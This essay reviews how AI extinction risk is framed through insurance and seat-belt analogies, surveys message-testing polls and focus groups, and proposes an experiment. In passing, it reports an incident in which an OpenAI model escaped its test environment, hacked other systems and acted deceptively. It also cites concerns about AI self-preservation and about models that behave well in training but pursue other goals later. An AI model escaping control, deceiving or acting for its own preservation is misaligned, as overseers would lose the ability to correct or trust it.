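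If the acceptable probability fell in exact proportion to the number of deaths, the bar would be far lower. The shuttle target allows 7/100,000 of a death per launch on average. To keep the average the same with eight billion lives at stake, the probability would have to be:

(7 / 100,000) / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 114 trillion

Price's principle sets no probability below which a risk can be ignored. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, people can cope with odds of 1 in 100 and even 1 in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. Nobody could show that a risk is that small. An accident rate per flight is also hard to apply to AI, because it isn't clear whether one "flight" is a new model, a year, or the whole development of the technology.

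Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction, and says this is nowhere near the tiny probabilities of Pascal's wager. His main argument is that nobody knows how to make sure an AI smarter than people would behave as its developers intend, so anyone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence. He would accept finding a cure for cancer a bit later in exchange for more safety. He also says that merely reducing the probability of catastrophe would be a win, and Jones uses numbers to make the same case for self-protection.

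### Critics who say the hazard is unknown and the remedy costly

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that people talk about AI risk without saying what the hazard is. He uses a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The expected loss from a house fire is the hazard (the chance of a fire) times the exposure (the value of the house) times the vulnerability (the share of that value the fire would destroy). For AI, the exposure is everyone's life, but Benthall thinks the word "AI" is too imprecise to name a hazard. This is a good objection to a slogan that likens AI to a house fire, but a weaker one against Bengio, who describes a particular danger, an AI that tries to preserve itself and treats people as a threat.

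Other critics think the same argument could be made against too many technologies. In Noahpinion's *my thoughts on ai safety*, the economics writer Noah Smith points out that people could predict unforeseen catastrophes from genetic engineering, video games and even universal literacy. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that no data supports a figure such as Hubinger's 10%.

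A different objection draws on car safety. In the Washington Examiner article *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who work at think tanks that favour lighter regulation, write that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. In 2017 Congress had failed to pass two bills that would have helped driverless cars spread. Frazier and Thierer grant that seat belts have made driving safer, but say such measures "can only go so far" because human drivers still get drunk, tired and distracted. They see the new technology as the real safety measure and argue that too much caution about it fills an "invisible graveyard".

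Frazier and Thierer admit that opponents of the bills can't be blamed for all the deaths. Their example is still a useful warning that a precaution can lead to deaths, which a seat belt hardly ever does. But the example depends on crash records, which allow people to compare driverless cars with human drivers and withdraw the cars if they do worse. Frazier and Thierer want "real-world results, not speculative fears" to guide policy, but people can't wait for such results when the risk is human extinction.

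These critics mostly want laws that deal with actual harm. Frazier and Thierer want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop and launch leading AI models. Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, would start with existing law. The investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks favour making AI companies liable for the damage they cause. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees but replies that supporting liability is no argument against regulation. Liability compensates people after a loss, so it is closer to fire insurance than most of AI safety advocates' proposals are. The threat of lawsuits might make companies more careful, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed billions, and no one would survive an extinction to bring a lawsuit.

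### Critics who think insurance sounds too mild

Some people think AI catastrophe is so likely that comparing it to a house fire would mislead the public. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Two of those colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that building superhuman AI soon would be "a death sentence". When the host summed up the argument as the claim that powerful AIs might greatly harm people, Soares wanted a little less emphasis on "might".

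Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have criticised insurance language directly, but an objection to it follows from their view. When an advocate says that even a 1% chance justifies precaution, perhaps only to meet sceptics halfway, listeners may come to believe that the chance is 1%. They may also expect the remedy to require little sacrifice. Seat belt comparisons have a further problem, because people who wear seat belts still drive. Wittasek (2026) writes in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* that cars kill about 39,000 Americans a year, and that nobody would accept them if a salesman described only their harms. A listener who accepts the seat belt comparison could conclude that AI, too, is worth having despite some deaths, but that trade-off makes no sense when the risk is extinction.

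Soares and Yudkowsky prefer to state the danger outright and ask for a much bigger response. Rutt's *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* lists banning the race to superintelligence among the topics of an interview with Soares. They do use analogies, but to explain why AI would go wrong. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food, which kept their ancestors healthy, and people later invented Oreos. Soares argues that, in the same way, an AI that behaves well in training may want something quite different once it is more capable.

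A forecast of near-certain death requires listeners to accept far more than an insurance framing does. A speaker could combine the two by saying that the danger is probably large, but that precaution would be sensible even if the risk were only 1%. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

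### How an analogy can harden a listener

A public bank of AI safety analogies collects comparisons together with points for and against them. Its compiler breaks an argument by analogy into parts, which for fire insurance would be:

1. The danger of a house fire justifies paying for protection.
2. The danger from AI is like a house fire in the ways that matter.
3. So the danger from AI justifies paying for protection.

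An opponent can attack any of the three lines. Someone who resents insurance bills may reject the first. Most of the disagreement is usually about the second, as in Benthall's complaint about the unknown hazard. Frazier and Thierer's "invisible graveyard" is a reason to reject the conclusion, regardless of one's view of the house fire comparison.

The compiler's own example is the argument that governments should regulate AI because, like cigarettes, it might do more harm than good. An opponent can reply that smokers die younger and so cost taxpayers less overall, which shifts the conversation from AI to cigarettes. The compiler worries that a weak analogy leads to "idea inoculation", in which people who have rejected a bad argument become resistant to better arguments for the same claim. That is a reason to save analogies for long conversations, where the speaker can answer objections immediately,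 but insurance and seat belt comparisons mostly appear in speeches, articles and posts.

This worry is plausible, but the compiler offers no experiment to support it. The metaphors in Sander van der Linden's climate study didn't backfire, but nobody argued against them, so the study can't show how listeners respond to an analogy followed by a good rebuttal. One suggestion from the AI safety community is to use several analogies and rely on none of them, so that the case still holds if one fails.

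Matthijs Maas, then at the Legal Priorities Project, surveyed the analogies people use for AI and identified 55 frames, including AI as a brain, a tool and a weapon. He warned that careless analogies, especially ones people have stopped questioning, can lead to ineffective or even dangerous laws. If lawmakers thought of AI as a washing machine, for example, they might require each product to be tested before sale but pay too little attention to what a system could do during development.

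Comparisons to Covid-19 can serve both sides of the AI debate. The columnist Ezra Klein likened worrying about AI to the first weeks of the pandemic, when people who told their families to stock up on toilet paper sounded like lunatics even though lockdowns were clearly coming. He used Covid to argue that a precaution can be right even when it sounds alarmist. Michael Lind used it as an example of alarmism, calling fear of extinction from AI "the new Covid panic".

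## What have tests of AI risk messages found?

No published poll or experiment appears to have tested whether comparing AI policy to insurance or a seat belt changes people's opinion of the policy. Researchers have tested many other messages about AI, mostly to find out which dangers move the public. Warnings of human extinction have done badly in these tests, which gives advocates a reason to look for other ways to talk about catastrophe. But support for AI safeguards is already so high in polls that an insurance comparison may not raise it much.

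### Extinction comes last

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages they had written about AI risk, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and chose the most and least compelling of the four. These two choices show how the participant ranks five of the six possible pairs. For example, if someone picks A as most compelling and D as least, only the order of B and C is unknown. Each participant saw each message about three times on average, so each message appeared roughly 3,500 times across the study.

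Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six.

MaxDiff ranks messages but can't show that any of them persuades people. A message scores zero if people pick it as best and as worst about equally often. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores balance around zero. Some of the 18 messages would have scored below zero even if all of them had made people keener to act, and one would still have come first if none had any effect. The study also had no control group. The extinction message's last place therefore shows only that people found other messages more compelling, not that talk of extinction puts people off.

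The question was also about taking action, whereas most advocates of the insurance comparison hope only that sceptics will tolerate a modest policy. A sceptic who tolerates the policy may never sign a petition.

The tactics Trippenbach and colleagues mention using in their messages include warnings of risk, appeals to consensus and storytelling, but not comparisons with insurance or seat belts. They found that the theme mattered more than the tactic. If that also holds for insurance comparisons, adding one to a message about extinction wouldn't make it effective. They partly attribute the poor results of such messages to people avoiding reminders of their own death and struggling to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. A comparison with a house or a car would make the precaution more familiar, but not the danger.

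Extinction also came last in a British randomised trial by Social Change Lab. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the trial took place in March 2026 and measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different harms. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index probably measures each harm relative to the others, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence than a stated intention, given how badly people's reports matched their behaviour in Schwalm and Slovic's seat belt study.

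Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the proposal for this research, proposed comparing messages about different harms, such as job losses, warfare and surveillance. A trial like that can show that messages about extinction move people less than messages about data centres, but not whether a calmer account of extinction would move them more.

Some people object to any such research. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He is more worried about organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. This objection is weaker against an insurance comparison, because the advocate is still talking about the danger that worries them. It would apply to someone who privately puts the risk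 at 30% but says 1% in public because that figure tests well.

### Focus groups before and after a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which moments persuade them. The script covered current problems such as job losses, then possible catastrophes, and then six policies, including government testing, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, and stronger export controls on AI chips.

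In July, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. George Shultz hoped for similar support from people who doubted the damage to the ozone layer. The July script did not mention insurance, however, and it also covered harm to children and the spread of data centres, so participants may have supported the policies for those reasons. But job losses are a poor reason to want a kill switch, and some participants may have been thinking like people who buy insurance.

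The July script failed to make a catastrophe believable. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations' systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July seemed plausible in August.

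Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no scores, and the incident wasn't the only change. The August script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Different people may also have reacted differently to the same script. The incident is the most likely explanation, but a proper test would have randomly assigned people to hear about either the incident or the executives' warnings, with the rest of the script unchanged.

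If the incident did make the difference, it gave participants a reason to believe in the danger, which an insurance comparison can't do. A homeowner already knows that houses burn down, but someone who hears that AI policy is like fire insurance may not believe there is anything to insure against. This is close to Benthall's complaint that nobody has named the hazard. Advocates could describe the incident first and then make the comparison, but that may not suit a speaker who wants precaution to sound ordinary. The incident seems to have made the danger more frightening as well as more believable, and participants began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

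The groups also questioned whether the protection would work. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that if the United States restrained itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Conservatives accepted regulation only grudgingly, and they liked specific measures better than "more regulation". An advocate speaking to them should probably compare insurance to a specific measure, such as a kill switch, rather than to regulation in general.

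### Polls with little room for improvement

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Respondents had to choose between two approaches on some questions, and on others they only had to say whether they agreed with or supported something.

| Question | For the safeguard | Against |
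|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI (agree or disagree) | 86% | 6% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release (support or oppose) | 71% | 13% |
| Formal review "like new drugs", or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| A formal review process before release (support or oppose) | 65% | 19% |
| Federal national-security testing (support or oppose) | 59% | 23% |

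The two questions about formal review come closest to testing a familiar comparison, since only one of them mentions drugs. Support was three points higher with the comparison, and opposition was one point higher. It is unclear from these figures whether mentioning drugs made any difference, because gaps this small could be due to chance and the question about drugs also differed in offering a light touch as the alternative.

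Pollsters have been comparing AI oversight to drug regulation since at least 2023. A Monmouth University poll, described in AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, found that 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and medical devices. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about regulation "akin to the FDA" in April 2023. These questions compare AI to products, as Brad Smith did with a washing machine, and people can accept such comparisons without having a view on the odds of a disaster.

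The off switch got the highest support in the table, 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one included no cost or counterargument. An insurance framing has to mention a premium, which makes it harder to agree with.

Support this high also leaves little room for a new message to raise it. Suppose an insurance comparison persuades one in five of the people who don't already support a policy. Support that starts at 50% will rise by 10 points, to 60%, but support that starts at 86% will rise by only 2.8 points, to 88.8%. A study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first change, and about 2,200 to detect the second. A researcher who tested the comparison on the off switch could easily conclude that it didn't work, even though it was equally persuasive in both cases.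 The same problem would arise in Britain, where the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* found that 88% of people thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm.

Opinion is more evenly split on other questions, and answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. Only 38% did when the alternative was data centres with safeguards. That 19-point drop is far larger than the effect of most wording changes. Similarly, an AI policy may seem like a sensible premium compared with doing nothing, but an expensive one compared with a cheaper policy that provides most of the same protection.

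Advisers already recommend familiar comparisons without evidence that they work. Safe to Say, a website with advice on AI messages, calls the line "Your local electrician follows code" the most effective way to reach conservative policymakers. But according to Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested*, the tests use 17 simulated audiences, and the site says the tests are neither polls nor focus groups. The line may well be good, but a simulated staffer's approval is weak evidence that a real staffer would like it.

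### How the public describes AI

UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* asked 2,911 British adults in December 2025 how they would explain AI to a friend, then sorted the metaphors in their answers. The researchers also sorted 465 metaphors from politicians, executives, officials and other elites.

| AI described as | Public | Elites |
|---|---|---|
| A brain or body | 23.8% | 5% |
| A machine | 21.9% | 8% |
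| A journey | 2.3% | About 19% |
| A race | Almost none | About 6% |

The public also described AI as a monster or something from science fiction (10.8%) and as a fake (8.2%). UK Compass concludes that the public doesn't use phrases like politicians' "charting a responsible course", and that anyone who wants to persuade people should start with the metaphors they already use.

The gap between the metaphors used by elites and the public is real, though the elite sample is small. It doesn't follow that communicators should use the public's metaphors, because those may not be the ones that persuade people. The report also contradicts this advice by recommending building metaphors for AI policy, such as blueprints and strong foundations, when only 0.4% of the public used building metaphors.

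An insurance comparison is also a different kind of metaphor because it describes the policy, not AI itself. Someone who thinks of AI as a brain could still think of safety testing as an insurance premium. A seat belt comparison may depend more on how people picture AI. Seat belts are fitted to machines, so the comparison may make less sense to someone who thinks of AI as a monster.

In the accompanying focus groups, some participants suggested familiar precautions of their own. Gary wanted AI images to carry a clear label "like a packet of cigarettes", enforced as food labels are. Deepak, an engineer, wanted testing and incident reports, which the report likens to aviation safety. These are all rules for products and industries, like most of the comparisons advocates use.

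UK Compass also ran dial tests of five policy messages, on a scale from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral. The message closest to the insurance argument said that Britain should keep AI under human control and build safeguards now to prevent "runaway risks". It scored lowest of the five both after ten seconds (53.9) and at the end (66.1). A message that proposed an independent regulator with the power to test AI systems and switch off unsafe ones finished at 72.2. Both messages offered protection, but the second explained who would provide it and how. The message about runaway risks did better once people had time to think, and one of the most worried groups of voters then gave it 77. This is mildly encouraging for the insurance argument, which depends just as much on reflection, though people who scroll past a post may never reflect on it.

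In the focus groups, Kirstie called talk of losing control of AI "scaremongering" and said it reminded her of the year 2000, when people feared that computers would fail because of the way they stored dates. Her example also supports taking warnings seriously, because companies and governments had spent years fixing their systems beforehand. When a precaution works, the danger can look exaggerated afterwards. Homeowners whose houses never burn down may also think the danger was exaggerated, but they don't usually accuse their insurers of scaremongering.

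### Can reading about AI risk change people's minds?

Warnings can change people's beliefs even if they rarely inspire action. Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and Britons, according to Neuroscience News. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about present harms such as discrimination. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms.

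In another experiment, short stories about AI risks raised concern more when they described a single victim than when they gave the scale of the problem in numbers, apparently because readers found the single-victim versions more vivid. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each read about one of several risks, including deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Every story increased concern. The most compelling was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, even though it was the only hypothetical one.

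An insurance comparison is closer to the statistical version, since it has a probability and a price but no victim. An advocate could add a story, such as one about a family who lost an uninsured house, but readers might then respond to the story and ignore the argument about price. Vivid facts and pictures also raised what people would pay for flood insurance in Bradt's study, probably in large part by worrying them, whereas an insurance framing isn't supposed to work by making people more afraid.

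Short messages seem to have little effect on opinions about AI. In an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), 58% of people who read no message supported the development of AI. A single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity lowered support to 55%, and a positive sentence raised it to 59%. Some participants also saw pictures. The insurance comparison is often a single sentence too.

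Longer arguments may do more, but the evidence for them is weak. In a pilot study, Wilson gave people a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, based on Ajeya Cotra's analogy about a young business person. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The pilot shows that readers can accept an analogy about AI, but Cotra's analogy explains why the danger is real, while an insurance comparison explains why precaution makes sense even if the danger is unlikely. The results also rely on people's own reports of how their views changed, and some may have said what they thought the researcher wanted to hear.

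### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of a familiar comparison. To do that, researchers would have to give every group the same facts, followed by one sentence that differs between groups but is similar in length. For example, every group could read that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next 20 years, that Congress could require safety tests before companies release the most powerful systems, and that the tests would cost each household $20 a year (these figures are invented).

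| Group | Extra sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | The tests would take several weeks and cover the largest AI systems. |
| Principle | It can be worth paying a little to guard against an unlikely disaster. |
| Insurance | Families pay for fire insurance every year without expecting a fire. |
| Seat belt | Drivers put on a seat belt every day without expecting a crash. |
| Alarm | If these systems escape our control, everyone you love could die. |

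The second group matters most because an insurance comparison combines a general principle with a familiar example. If the principle alone works as well as the insurance sentence, mentioning insurance adds nothing. If the insurance sentence works better, people are probably drawing on their views of their own insurance.

Stating the probability stops readers from guessing it. Otherwise, people who read about seat belts might assume a smaller danger than the other groups do, and that assumption could explain any difference in support. The researchers could also tell half of each group that the chance is 10%, to see whether the comparison stops working when the danger is no longer unlikely.

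After reading, everyone would say how likely they think a catastrophe is, how afraid they feel, whether they think the writer is exaggerating, and whether they support the tests. Because support may start very high, the researchers should also ask people the most they would pay each year. They should report how many would pay nothing, since people tend either to refuse insurance or to pay a great deal for it.

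The alarming text is included partly to check that the experiment can detect an effect. If even that text changed nothing, a failure of the insurance text would be only weak evidence against the insurance comparison. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses the same precaution. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, but some participants read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks, to show whether a single reading session could shift opinion at all.

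The experiment would have to be large. Successful climate messages often have effects of around d = 0.1, half the size that researchers usually call small. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people

A study with five groups would need about 7,850 people. If Trippenbach and colleagues had split their 1,063 participants into five groups, they could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.27 or more.

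To find out whether the comparison works better on sceptics than on everyone else, the researchers would need four times as many people. If half of the participants were sceptics, detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effects on the two halves would take about 6,280 people in each group. Recruiting only sceptics would be much cheaper. With 1,570 in each group, the researchers could find out whether the comparison persuades the people it is meant for, but not whether it persuades them more than others.

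Researchers could then show half of the participants a reply, such as Frazier and Thierer's argument that excessive caution about driverless cars has led to deaths, and ask everyone about their support again. If the reply reduced support more among people who had read the insurance sentence than among those who had read the plain one, that would be the first experimental evidence that using an analogy that is then rebutted can do more harm than using none.
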